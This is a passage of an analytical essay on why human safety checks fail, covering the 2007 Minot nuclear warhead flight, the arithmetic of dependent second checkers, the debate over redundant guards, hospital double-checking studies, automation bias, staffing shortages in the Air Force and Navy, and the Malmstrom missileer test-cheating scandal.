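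Only some of this is relevant to Minot. A payload label isn't hidden in clutter, and a person who shines a flashlight on it has little doubt about what it shows. The handlers could also go back to a window whenever they liked, so Fleck and Mitroff's wrong-key explanation doesn't apply. The evidence about how long people look is more useful. As targets get rarer, people answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A handler who has never found a warhead on a ferry pylon may likewise look at fewer missiles, and eventually at none.

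That last step is an extrapolation, because the volunteers were shown every image and could not skip the search. It also isn't inevitable, since the munitions crew at Barksdale did look.

### Individuals or the system

Raaberg and the Board explained this history differently. Raaberg wrote that the handling team's failures "as a team and as individuals" were the root cause of the flight. He also blamed the sergeants who supervised the scheduling. He maintained that the Air Force's nuclear procedures were valid and that the breakdown occurred at the level of the wing and below. The Board thought the underlying problems had built up over more than a decade. They differed partly because an Air Force commander had told Raaberg to establish the facts and assign accountability, while the Pentagon had asked the Board for root and systemic causes.

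Raaberg's account better explains why people in the same system behaved differently. The Barksdale munitions crew and the Minot handlers belonged to the same shrinking bomber force, but only the Barksdale crew read the labels. Minot's maintenance chief objected to the move while colleagues were hitching the trailer. If the decline of the nuclear mission fully determined what airmen did, the Barksdale crew and the maintenance chief should have let the pylon through as well.

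Individual carelessness does much less to explain why so many people failed in the same way. A few careless people would not lead crews at two bases to misread "verify", or make spot checks normal in a bomber squadron. Raaberg's own evidence on training suggests causes beyond the individuals he blamed, and he conceded that the changes in training were "deeply rooted".

The Board gives the history that his account leaves out. The Air Force took its bombers off daily nuclear alert in September 1991 and dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had run them, the following June. By 2007, B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on nuclear work. Most of the people handling the weapons had never served on alert. They had come to see the job as an exercise in taking weapons out, hanging them on a bomber, taking them down and putting them back.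 No headquarters above the wing focused on the bombers' nuclear mission, so nobody senior was well placed to notice that the 45-minute check had got shorter.

The land-based missile force is a rough comparison. It kept a single mission, a dedicated headquarters and signed custody transfers. This supports the Board's view only weakly, because missile warheads travel on public roads, which is reason enough to sign for them.

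On 25 June 2007 a two-person handling crew at Minot failed an unannounced evaluation of how it entered a shelter and checked the missiles inside. The sergeant on that crew was in the same role on 29 August, when the team collected GZ203. Raaberg called this the only "sliver of a trend" he had found. It is evidence against both the sergeant and the squadron, because both had learned that he was doing the check wrongly, and the squadron still had him opening shelters nine weeks later.

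## Why the second checker relies on the first

Habit can explain why one airman stops reading payload labels, but it doesn't explain as well why a second airman, sent to check the same missiles, fails to make up for it. The two-person Minot handling crew that failed its evaluation in June 2007 failed as a pair. How much a second person adds depends on how often that person examines the item instead of accepting a colleague's word.

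### The arithmetic of a pair

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of faults. If they work independently, the second misses 10 percent of the faults the first missed, so the pair misses 1 percent of all faults.

Now let d, for dependence, be the share of cases in which the second checker signs on the first's word. In those cases the pair does no better than the first checker alone. In the rest, the second checker looks and misses a share m2 of the faults. If the first checker misses a share m1, the pair misses:

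m1 × [d + (1 − d) × m2]

If both miss rates are 10 percent and the second checker doesn't look half the time (d = 0.5), the pair misses 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10), or 5.5 percent of errors. The table gives this and other cases, assuming that the second checker always misses 10 percent when he or she looks.

| First checker misses | d | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
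| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 11% |

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults, the pair's miss rate rises by 0.9 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in d, the share of the time the second checker takes the first's word. An independent pair misses only 1 percent of faults, so a second checker who takes a colleague's word one time in ten lets nearly twice as many through.

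The last row covers a first checker who relaxes because a second one exists. If the first checker's miss rate rises from 10 to 20 percent and d is 0.5, the pair misses 11 percent of faults, compared with 10 percent for one attentive person working alone. At that 20 percent miss rate, the pair does worse than the attentive person whenever d is above about 0.44. The unit is then using two people for a weaker check, although its records show two signatures.

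Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that a fault the first checker missed is no harder than average for the second to catch. If nine faults in ten are obvious and the tenth cannot be detected from the information at hand, each checker misses 10 percent, and so does the pair, even if d is zero and both work hard.

The formula also uses the same d for every item. A second checker may look harder when the first seems unsure, which would help, or may defer most on complicated items, where the first is most likely to be wrong. The formula also allows only for looking or not looking, although someone who has been told what to expect can look at a label and still misread it.

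Finally, it counts a fault as dealt with once someone notices it. Minot's maintenance chief noticed, and the pylon left anyway.

### Where the reliance comes from

Two checkers may not be independent, even if neither trusts the other, because both use the same source. Most of Minot's munitions squadron, for example, used the same slides.

A first checker can also pass on the answer directly. Nurses call a double check "primed" if one nurse gives the other the information to verify, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five units of insulin, yes?" The second nurse then tends to look for signs that the answer is right. Koyama and colleagues (2020), who reviewed research on double-checking medicines in hospitals, doubted that any real check is completely independent. Even a nurse who hears no answer knows whose work it is, and may trust it more if the colleague is experienced.

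Rank makes this worse. A junior nurse might not correct a senior one, and the same review reports that observers saw this in a simulated ward. In a military unit, the senior person may also be the junior's supervisor. Courtesy has a similar effect between equals, since reading every label after a friend has said "I've done them" can look like an accusation. None of the hospital or cockpit studies described here measured courtesy separately, so the size of its effect is unknown.

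Psychologists have studied two other causes more closely. Diffusion of responsibility means each person feels less answerable for a result when others share it. Social loafing means people put in less effort in a group than they would alone. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people use automated aids, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski. People in groups of three thought of only 75 percent as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much closer to inspection.

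The presence of other people can improve performance too. In a 1920 experiment that Skitka also describes, 93 percent of participants produced more word associations with others present. The psychologist Robert Zajonc tried to reconcile the two sets of results by proposing that an audience strengthens whatever a person is already inclined to do. If he was right, a partner would reinforce an inspector's tendency to be careful or hasty. That would fit what happened in the shelter at Minot, although nobody has tested the idea on weapons handlers.

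The fighter pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 were supposed to identify the helicopters independently. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, recounts that the second pilot couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The formula applies only when the first checker does the first check, so it doesn't cover cases like this one, where each checker takes the other's word and there may be no check at all.

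### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this could backfire. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he applied the engineering idea of redundancy to guards. Redundancy means providing more than one way to do a job, so that the job fails only if all of them fail.

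His first worry was the common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of an airliner, in which he assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would destroy the other engines too, as a fire might. If failures are rare, a second engine cuts the risk of a crash to about 0.8 times that of a single-engine plane, because twice as many engines can fail but only 40 percent of failures are fatal. A third engine raises the risk to about 1.2 times. For guards, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and each new recruit adds a chance of hiring one.

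He also worried about "social shirking", his term for people doing less because they believe others will take up the slack. He argued that engineers seldom consider it because mechanical parts, unlike guards, are "unaware of each other's existence".

Extra protection can also tempt people to take more risk, which Sagan called overcompensation. He thought Vaughan had not explained why managers followed the rules so readily the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch instead of asking for a delay. He attributed their behavior to the second rubber ring behind the first in the booster joint. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters had supported a postponement because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. But the cold made both rings less resilient.

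Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, made the most direct reply to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He accepted that guards affect one another but objected that Sagan had assumed the size of the effect. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn kept the 75 percent starting point but multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The table shows the force's combined effectiveness under each assumption.

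| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Sagan's curve collapses at six guards, while Bunn's peaks at about 92 percent and then declines gradually. Bunn thought his was more plausible because many sites use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe the guards become useless. He also noted that no public data show the curve's true shape.

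The second row matters most for a paired check, and the two men nearly agree on it. Two shirking guards do better than one under either assumption, though two guards would reach 94 percent if neither shirked. Each guard would have to drop from 75 percent to below 50 before the pair did worse than one, because under both assumptions each guard still succeeds or fails independently. So a pair probably does worse than a single checker only when shirking is combined with dependence, as in the last row of the earlier table.

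Bunn also argued that more people can help, because a larger force can defeat a single turncoat and a very small one may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule. He noted that Russia uses a three-person rule for the guards of its nuclear weapons.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan describes other critics who attacked different parts of the argument. Apostolakis questioned whether an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers. Carroll argued that redundancy mainly makes people feel safe.

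Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation in which officials hire guards whenever security seems too low. The number of infiltrators grows with the force, and grows faster once the force is too large for the organization to supervise. Security rose at first, then fell before reaching the desired level. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more harmful, while overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms could produce a decline if they are strong enough, but Ghaffarzadegan chose their strength, as Sagan had.

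Real cases are also hard to interpret. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the psychologist Donald Norman used NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspected that the fault survived partly because so many people were checking. He may be right, but a hundred diligent reviewers would also have missed the fault if they had all worked from the same wrong drawing.

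### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals offer better evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, and researchers can count the mistakes. Koyama's group searched the literature up to October 2018 and found 13 studies that had measured the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it. They rated only three as good. Five relied at least partly on staff to report their own errors, and such reports miss most errors. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

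The largest trial, by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit over 46 weeks. The wards switched between one nurse and two. Two nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses and single nurses made 2.98, a drop of 29 percent. An independent second checker who missed 10 percent of faults would have cut errors by 90 percent. Taken literally, the formula gives a d of about 0.68. That is probably too high, because it attributes every remaining error to the second nurse's reliance on the first, including mistakes that no second nurse could have seen and any that occurred because the first nurse took less care. The researchers also counted some errors only from voluntary reports.

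A trial of 5,238 insulin injections at a large American hospital first seemed to show fewer errors with a double check. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. Even this weaker result was biased in favour of double-checking, because nurses in that group reported their own errors while researchers checked the other group's records.

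Two of the three good studies tested whether double-checking prevents errors. In a study by Härkänen and colleagues, trained nurses watched 1,058 doses being given on wards in a Finnish hospital and compared what they saw with the patients' records. The odds of an error were 56 percent lower when two nurses checked. The study did not assign the checks at random, though, so the nurses who double-checked may have been more careful in other ways.

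Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to treat a simulated patient with either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or midazolam, a sedative that required only one. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in each case. Among single checkers, 9 percent caught the wrong dose, compared with 33 percent of those double-checking. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54 and 100 percent. The sample was small, and Koyama's group classifies the result as not significant. Nurses may also be warier of insulin whatever the policy.

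If the figures are roughly right, a second nurse helped a good deal, but two thirds of the double checks still missed a wrong dose. Catching the wrong dose took more than reading a name on a label, and people may be most tempted to accept a colleague's figure on checks like that. Second nurses caught each planted error more often when they checked independently than when they had been primed. Alsulami and colleagues observed 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital and found a similar weak point. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time.

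The best evidence on priming comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study in which trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Most nurses complied, but only about 1 percent of the 3,563 doses, or roughly 36, got an independent check, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an online summary of the study. Nearly all the other double checks were primed, and errors were no fewer or less severe with primed checks than with a single nurse.

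This comes close to showing that a hospital can run a paired check thousands of times and gain nothing, but 36 doses are too few to judge whether independent checks fail. According to a patient-safety site's summary of *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose that did not require it. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a real question, and the colleague may look properly. Or the nurses who ask may be the careful ones, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

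Koyama, Li and Westbrook worked on both the review and the Sydney study, so the two are not fully independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization, agreed with the review that good studies are scarce. But in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it urged hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable, because most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

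Newer research has not settled the matter. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, hospital staff found or avoided a median of 6 of 8 hazards but performed a median of only 1 of the 7 items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the item they did most often. Doctors did no better than nurses.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, does not clearly show that double-checking prevents errors. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no double check did not differ reliably from those that checked everything. If the second nurse were preventing the errors, the units without one should have looked worst. The units also reported their own errors, and a unit that looks harder for mistakes will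 report more of them.

### Crews and automated aids

Aviation researchers asked whether two people catch an automated system's mistakes better than one. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center on experiments in which an automated aid served as the first checker.

In one study, 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The researchers told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

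This is close to a direct measurement of dependence. People without the aid missed 3 percent of the events, but people whose aid had missed them first missed 41 percent. With those figures, the formula gives a d of about 0.39. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the rest, so a good first checker can be worth having even when it makes the second less careful.

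In the follow-up experiment, Skitka's team tested 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. For both groups, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either number. Telling students about these specific kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

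The experiment gave the second person at most a modest chance to help. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the screen. That may be realistic, since real co-pilots have other work, but it means the experiment tested a distracted partner. The participants were also students with nothing at stake. A parallel study at NASA used professional pilots and found that crews still made these errors, but it included no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

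Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, which may help explain why some people resist relying on it. The researchers tried to create that feeling by telling some pilots they would be accountable, but this had no significant effect. The link emerged only in a later analysis, so it may reflect existing differences between pilots.

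The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Similarly, an airman who testifies at an inquiry that his team checked a pylon may sincerely recall a check that he only expected to happen.

### From the ward to the weapons shelter

The hospital task resembles the one at Minot. A nurse compares a drug label with an order, and a handler compares a payload label with a schedule. Both checks are short, repetitive and easy to sign for without doing. There is little reason to think priming would affect nurses but not airmen, so the effect found in Sydney probably runs in the same direction for airmen, though its size may differ.

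Faults are far rarer in a weapons shelter than in a hospital. Koyama's group puts errors at 20 to 25 percent of hospital doses, so nurses know from experience that colleagues make mistakes. Handlers at Minot could work for years without finding a warhead on a ferry pylon, and every uneventful trip gave them another reason to trust the previous checker. Military pairs may therefore depend on each other more than nurses do. Air Force training, the explicit duty to stop a wrong act, and the severity of the possible harm all work against this dependence. But Minot's handlers had that duty and still did not read the labels.

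Military units do sometimes make redundancy work. Remembered Sky's *Part 3*, which discusses aircraft carriers, describes it as necessary wherever a failure could have serious consequences. But a mistake on a flight deck, unlike one in a shelter, tends to show within minutes, in front of many people it could hurt. At Minot, nobody was close to being hurt by the unread label, and more than a day passed before anyone knew about it.

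The hospital and cockpit studies measured mistakes, so they provide almost no evidence about sabotage or theft. A partner who never looks at a label may still deter both by being in the room. Finding that paired checks catch few errors therefore doesn't show that the second person is useless.

Nobody can yet estimate d for a military pair from this evidence. Neither Minot inquiry measured how often a second checker caught what a first had missed. Bunn had suggested collecting such data for guard forces from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage. He wanted people from outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be leaving the work to one another.

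## What staff shortages do to a check

When a staff shortage leaves no second checker, the first checker's result goes unreviewed, just as it does when a colleague signs without looking. In the earlier example, the second checker accepted the first's result without checking one time in ten, and the pair missed 1.9 percent of faults. If the second post is also empty for three checks in ten, d rises from 0.1 to 0.37 and the pair misses 4.3 percent, more than twice as many, even though the remaining staff work as carefully as before.

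A unit that is short of people usually still has to move the weapon or sail the ship. Its commanders can leave the second post empty, fill it with someone untrained, assign it to someone already busy, or approve an exception.

### Posts that were filled on paper

The fullest account of the Air Force's shortages is *The Air Force’s Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed the task force in June 2008, under former defense secretary James Schlesinger. He was responding to the Minot flight and to a second error, in which the military had sent Taiwan four nuclear missile components instead of helicopter batteries.

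The task force traced many of the shortages to a 2005 budget decision. To pay for new equipment, the Air Force agreed to reduce its force by about 40,000 people over several years, and its leaders cut the nuclear units severely. One munitions flight, a subdivision of a squadron, went from 94 authorized posts for nuclear weapons maintenance to 33. Part of that cut made sense because the Air Force had retired one of its weapon systems, but its own manpower agency later concluded that too many posts had been removed.

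Units also lacked people for the posts they still had. One bomb wing had 67 percent of its authorized crew chiefs, who look after individual aircraft on the ground, and could not fly about a fifth of its training flights. The Defense Science Board found 13 of 31 posts empty in the Air Force component of US Strategic Command, the joint command responsible for nuclear deterrence. The command had spread its own nuclear work across 24 offices. The most senior officer who handled that work daily was one rank below the grade set for the post.

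Some of these gaps did not show in the Air Force's records. An airman could volunteer for a tour in Iraq or Afghanistan by sending an internet message, and the personnel center could accept without asking the airman's commander. Tours usually lasted a year, and the center often sent no replacement until the tour ended. Meanwhile, the unit's reports still listed the post as filled. One commander told Schlesinger's task force that this was in effect a "tax" on his staff. Ambitious airmen had good reason to volunteer, because promotion boards could see who had deployed.

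Units' staffing documents did not consistently mark which posts the nuclear work depended on, so a personnel officer could unknowingly send away half of a qualified pair. Like a rubber-stamped form, the staffing record was misleading because it listed a post as filled when the person was absent.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with commanders, who have an interest in asking for more people. The figures of 94 and 33 posts are more reliable because they are authorized numbers that a later study examined. The task force wanted the Air Force to label critical nuclear posts "must fill", to give the people in them the same credit as those deployed overseas, and to let commanders contest a volunteer's departure.

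### The supervisors who were missing at Minot

Minot's problem was more a shortage of people who knew the work than a shortage of staff overall. Raaberg described a series of personnel changes and absences among the munitions squadron's supervisors in July and August 2007.

The production superintendent's departure was probably the most damaging. He normally ran the section heads' weekly planning meetings. After more than two years in the job, he had applied to retire and begun training a successor. He doubted that the new man could do the work and told the squadron's leaders so, but they did not look for anyone else. The superintendent then missed the most important meetings of his last weeks.

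His absence coincided with several others. An acting superintendent led the meeting of 15 August, where the slides listed the wrong task for both pylons. The head of the weapons maintenance section did not attend and sent someone else without instructions, while his deputy was working a different shift. At the meeting the following Tuesday, one participant did not know what was in the schedule because he had missed the session that set it. On 27 August, two days before the move, a supervisor went on leave and handed over to someone who had not attended the previous week's meeting. Another key person, in the section that compiled the schedule, was busy with other duties.

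Raaberg thought that only two people in the squadron really knew from day to day which pylons the technicians had prepared. They were the retiring superintendent and the maintenance chief who objected by telephone on the morning of the move. Raaberg was convinced that the superintendent would have stopped the mistake, because he understood the whole plan and used to attend every meeting. This is a plausible guess.

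The squadron's staffing list would not have revealed this weakness. Nearly every relevant supervisory post was filled, and each section sent a representative to sign the weekly cover sheet. A unit can fill all its posts and still depend on one or two people to recognize a mistake. If one retires and the other doesn't attend the meetings, the remaining supervisors can check one another's work all week without being able to spot the mistake.

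### A crew of the minimum size

A shortage of labor also helped put the missiles on an aircraft. Moving them by road would have taken 16 months longer and 27,600 more working hours, roughly a year's work for 14 people. The Air Force also planned to abolish 273 posts in two maintenance specialties on 1 July 2009, and needed the people in them to finish the job. A 24-month move by road starting in March 2007 would have ended only a few months before that date.

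The extra hours were for additional handling and testing. Some of that work might have given people another chance to notice a live warhead, though Raaberg does not say what the tests would have involved.

The crew was small because the bomber squadron at Barksdale decided that its ferry flights needed only the minimum crew the flight manual allowed, which ruled out having two weapons-qualified navigators check the missiles. People in the operations group told Raaberg that the flights were hauling "carcasses" from one place to another. Minot's wing flew the same kind of mission with full crews. Raaberg does not report that Barksdale had no second navigator to send, so the small crew looks more like a judgment about the importance of the job than a shortage.

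Barksdale's leaders also ignored a rule about qualifications. The order for the ferry flights required crew members to be trained and current in nuclear work. The instructor pilot who commanded the flight was not, and Raaberg found that another member of the wing had also flown without the qualification. A senior officer had read the requirement and told his staff he thought it was too restrictive, but he neither enforced it nor asked headquarters to change it. In effect, he waived the requirement without a written waiver that his superiors could have refused.

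The pilot's missing qualification probably did not cause the failure, because checking the payloads was the radar navigator's job. But the wing treated other nuclear requirements similarly. Barksdale had to practice preparing its bombers for nuclear war twice a year, with at least 40 aircraft each time. Over three years it prepared about 60, but Raaberg calculated that it should have prepared almost 200. In July 2007, having already cut back, it asked to be excused from both of that year's exercises.

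Raaberg recommended that two weapons-qualified people inspect every missile before a flight, whatever its payload, and record the result in the aircraft's forms. Under that rule, a squadron could no longer free up a crew member by skipping the second check. But the rule would not make the two inspections independent, because two navigators walking around the aircraft together could easily rely on each other.

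### Cuts in the missile force

Missile units can't do less work when they lose people, because their crews are on alert every hour of the year. The force went through repeated cuts between 1993 and 2009, according to *A year later* (Lowther, 2015). Lowther had served on an Air Force team that investigated problems in the missile force, and he returned to its three bases a year later to see what had changed.

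He found that the cuts had removed the mid-level officers who used to guide the junior ones, along with many support staff. The office that planned future missile systems, for example, once had a lieutenant colonel and three majors. By 2015, a single major did all of their work in addition to another job.

Career rules further reduced the number of experienced officers. After a first tour, usually of four years, the Air Force transferred many missileers to space operations, where promotion prospects were better, and few came back. Schlesinger's task force also reported that squadrons had lost their personnel clerks, so squadron leaders did the paperwork themselves, which competed with the nuclear mission for their time. Guards routinely worked extended weeks and remained on call by telephone.

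Nobody could say exactly how much harm the cuts in missile maintenance technicians had done. The Air Force had set their staffing levels decades earlier and had no formal method for working out how many it needed. It began a study in late 2006.

The shortage removed people who trained and supervised the launch officers and had time to notice when they were struggling. Neither account describes a launch center with only one officer in it. A launch takes two people, so a commander short of crews cannot quietly drop one. Losing the support staff is less obvious because the two-person rule still looks intact from outside. Lowther adds that understaffing led to mistakes, and the mistakes led to harsher inspections, which put more pressure on the same overworked people.

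In 2009 the Air Force created Global Strike Command to reunite its bombers and land-based missiles, but did not give it enough people or money. After the cheating scandal of January 2014, the command received funding for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them for 20th Air Force, which runs the missile bases. They included guards, technicians, supply staff and missileers. Each missile squadron regained two assistant operations officers to fill the gap between its commander and its crews, who were mostly lieutenants and junior captains. Under a new career plan, missileers would spend three years on crew duty and then three as instructors or evaluators, so the people judging a crew would have much more experience.

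The Air Force still had to recruit and train people to fill these posts. Lowther wrote only a year after the reforms began. Some of the experienced missileers he met worried that a later commander would move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

### Permission to sail without the training

The US Navy's ships in Japan had a formal way to make exceptions. On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

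Navy crews must earn certificates in tasks such as seamanship and renew them periodically. In *Navy Readiness*, its September 2017 testimony, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 37 percent of the warfare certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June. This was more than five times the share it had reported in 2015. The ships in Japan were in constant demand and, unlike ships based in the United States, had no dedicated training periods in their schedules.

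A ship with an expired certificate could keep operating if a higher headquarters approved its "risk assessment and mitigation plan", which set out how the crew would manage in the meantime. The approval was a paired check, since someone outside the ship was supposed to judge whether it was safe to send the crew to sea. But the people requesting the exception and the people granting it both wanted the ship available, and refusing meant finding another ship.

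The Navy examined the arrangement in its *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) and concluded that risks in the western Pacific had built up gradually until commanders saw them as normal and no longer recognized that their methods of judging readiness had stopped working. Each plan may have looked reasonable by itself, but it was a mistake to keep approving them when more than a third of the certificates had lapsed, because by then the plans had replaced the training they were meant to postpone.

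Expired certificates alone don't explain the collisions, because a certificate is an imperfect guide to how well a crew works. But the McCain case shows how full staffing can hide a watch's lack of qualifications. Several of the sailors controlling the ship's steering were on temporary loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a significantly different steering system. The Navy concluded in its account of the collision that they had not been trained enough to make up for the difference.

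The Navy then withdrew the existing plans and set up Naval Surface Group Western Pacific to oversee the training and certification of the ships based in Japan. That separated the job of judging a crew from the job of sending it on missions.

In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Navy still lacked nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors it needed for its aircraft carriers, surface ships and attack submarines. The office surveyed executive officers, who are second in command of their ships, and 63 percent said that insufficient crews made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. It also found that the Navy could not reliably say how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were available for duty. The Air Force had the same problem in 2008, when it counted absent airmen as present in its reports.

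### What more people would not have prevented

Shortages explain only part of what happened at Minot. The team that opened the shelter was complete, with one person to control entry, two to open the doors and inspect the missiles, a sentry and two drivers. The airman who said he had never inspected a weapon needed training, and a seventh person with no more training than he had would not have helped.

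More staff alone would probably not have fixed these checks. The control room was staffed, but its controller also lacked training. Additional section heads would have signed the schedule based on the same slides, and more people in the handling section would probably have answered the maintenance chief's warning with more assurances based on the same whiteboard.

The shortcuts at the bomber bases are also hard to attribute to vacancies. Hiring more people who misread "verify" would have added signatures without improving the check. A second navigator might have found the warheads by inspecting the missiles on the bomber's other wing, but might also have spot-checked only one missile.

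Staffing may have mattered less directly, since people take shortcuts when they have too much to do. Minot's handlers often worked through lunch to finish their tasks, but Raaberg blamed their long hours on a domineering section chief. Neither he nor the Defense Science Board linked the shortcuts to a particular unfilled position.

The strongest argument that staffing mattered at Minot is therefore about experience. A capable successor to the production superintendent might well have noticed that the squadron had prepared one pylon and scheduled another. Schlesinger's task force documented the shortages in more detail than anyone else, but it agreed with Raaberg that the flight resulted from a breakdown in "training, discipline, supervision, and leadership".

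## Malmstrom, 2013 to 2014: how the demand for perfect scores corrupted the tests

The Air Force tested its missile launch officers every month on whether they still knew their job. At Malmstrom, dozens of them shared test answers by phone for about two years before investigators found out. The two-person launch rule still held, since each launch center had two officers and neither could launch a missile alone. But the rule also assumes that each officer knows the work well enough to notice the other's mistakes, and the cheating made one of the Air Force's main ways of checking that unreliable.

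### Three tests a month

Malmstrom's missile wing ran 150 Minuteman III missiles. Crews of two officers watched over them from underground launch centers in 24-hour shifts called alerts. The Air Force calls these officers missileers, and most were in their twenties.

Every month a missileer took three written tests of about 30 questions each, with a pass mark of 90 percent. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran Global Strike Command, described the system in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the transcript of a briefing on 27 March. The tests covered the handling of codes, the operation of the missiles, and "emergency war orders", the messages that tell crews to target and launch them. Staff at Malmstrom wrote the questions, and the wing's operations support squadron ran the tests after crews had worked through a study packet,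 a practice test and a classroom session.

Missileers formally qualified through a separate evaluation, which was good for 12 months, and the monthly tests were meant to keep their skills fresh in between. Lieutenant General Mike Holmes found that leaders and crews instead treated each month's tests as a new certification. Wilson had chosen him in January 2014 to lead a commander-directed investigation, an inquiry that a commander orders into matters under his or her command.

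Missileers could stay on duty with a test score of 90 percent, but they needed a higher one to advance. An alert that went well gave commanders nothing to measure, so they ranked their officers by test scores, which also went into performance reports. Missileers who failed a test were unlikely to become instructors or evaluators, and those who already had such a job could lose it. Instructors stood about two alerts a month instead of eight, according to an independent review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014), so a perfect record was also a way to spend less time in the launch center. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that in some cases promotions depended only on test scores.

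A perfect score is much harder to get than the 90 percent needed to pass. Suppose an officer has a 98 percent chance of answering any question correctly. On a 30-question test, which allows three mistakes, this officer passes more than 99 times in 100 but gets a perfect score only 55 percent of the time. The chance of perfect scores on all three tests in a month is about 16 percent. In a squadron of such officers, about five out of six would fail each month to get the perfect scores they thought their careers required.

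The same arithmetic could have served as a warning. If nine officers in ten score 100 on a test of that length, either they know the answers to about 99.6 percent of the questions or some of them are getting help.

### What two perfect scores prove

Cheating on a written test can hide that a launch officer knows too little to catch a partner's errors. The independent pair in the earlier example missed 1 percent of faults. If the second checker knew so little that he or she missed half of all faults, the pair would miss 5 percent. Because of the cheating, a commander looking at two scores of 100 could not tell which kind of pair was on alert.

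Partners who learn from the same text message may have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the message contains a wrong answer, neither officer will correct the other, as happened with the slides at Minot.

Wilson maintained that the officers had cheated only to get perfect scores and that none had needed the answers to pass. He may well be right, since the pass mark was forgiving and they had all passed a formal evaluation, but the monthly scores could no longer support his claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* reports that Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of US Strategic Command, ordered the entire missile force to take a new proficiency test by the close of business on 16 January 2014. Such short notice left little time to pass answers around, so the results are better evidence of what the officers knew than any scores from the previous two years, although they cover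 only a week when the force was under close scrutiny.

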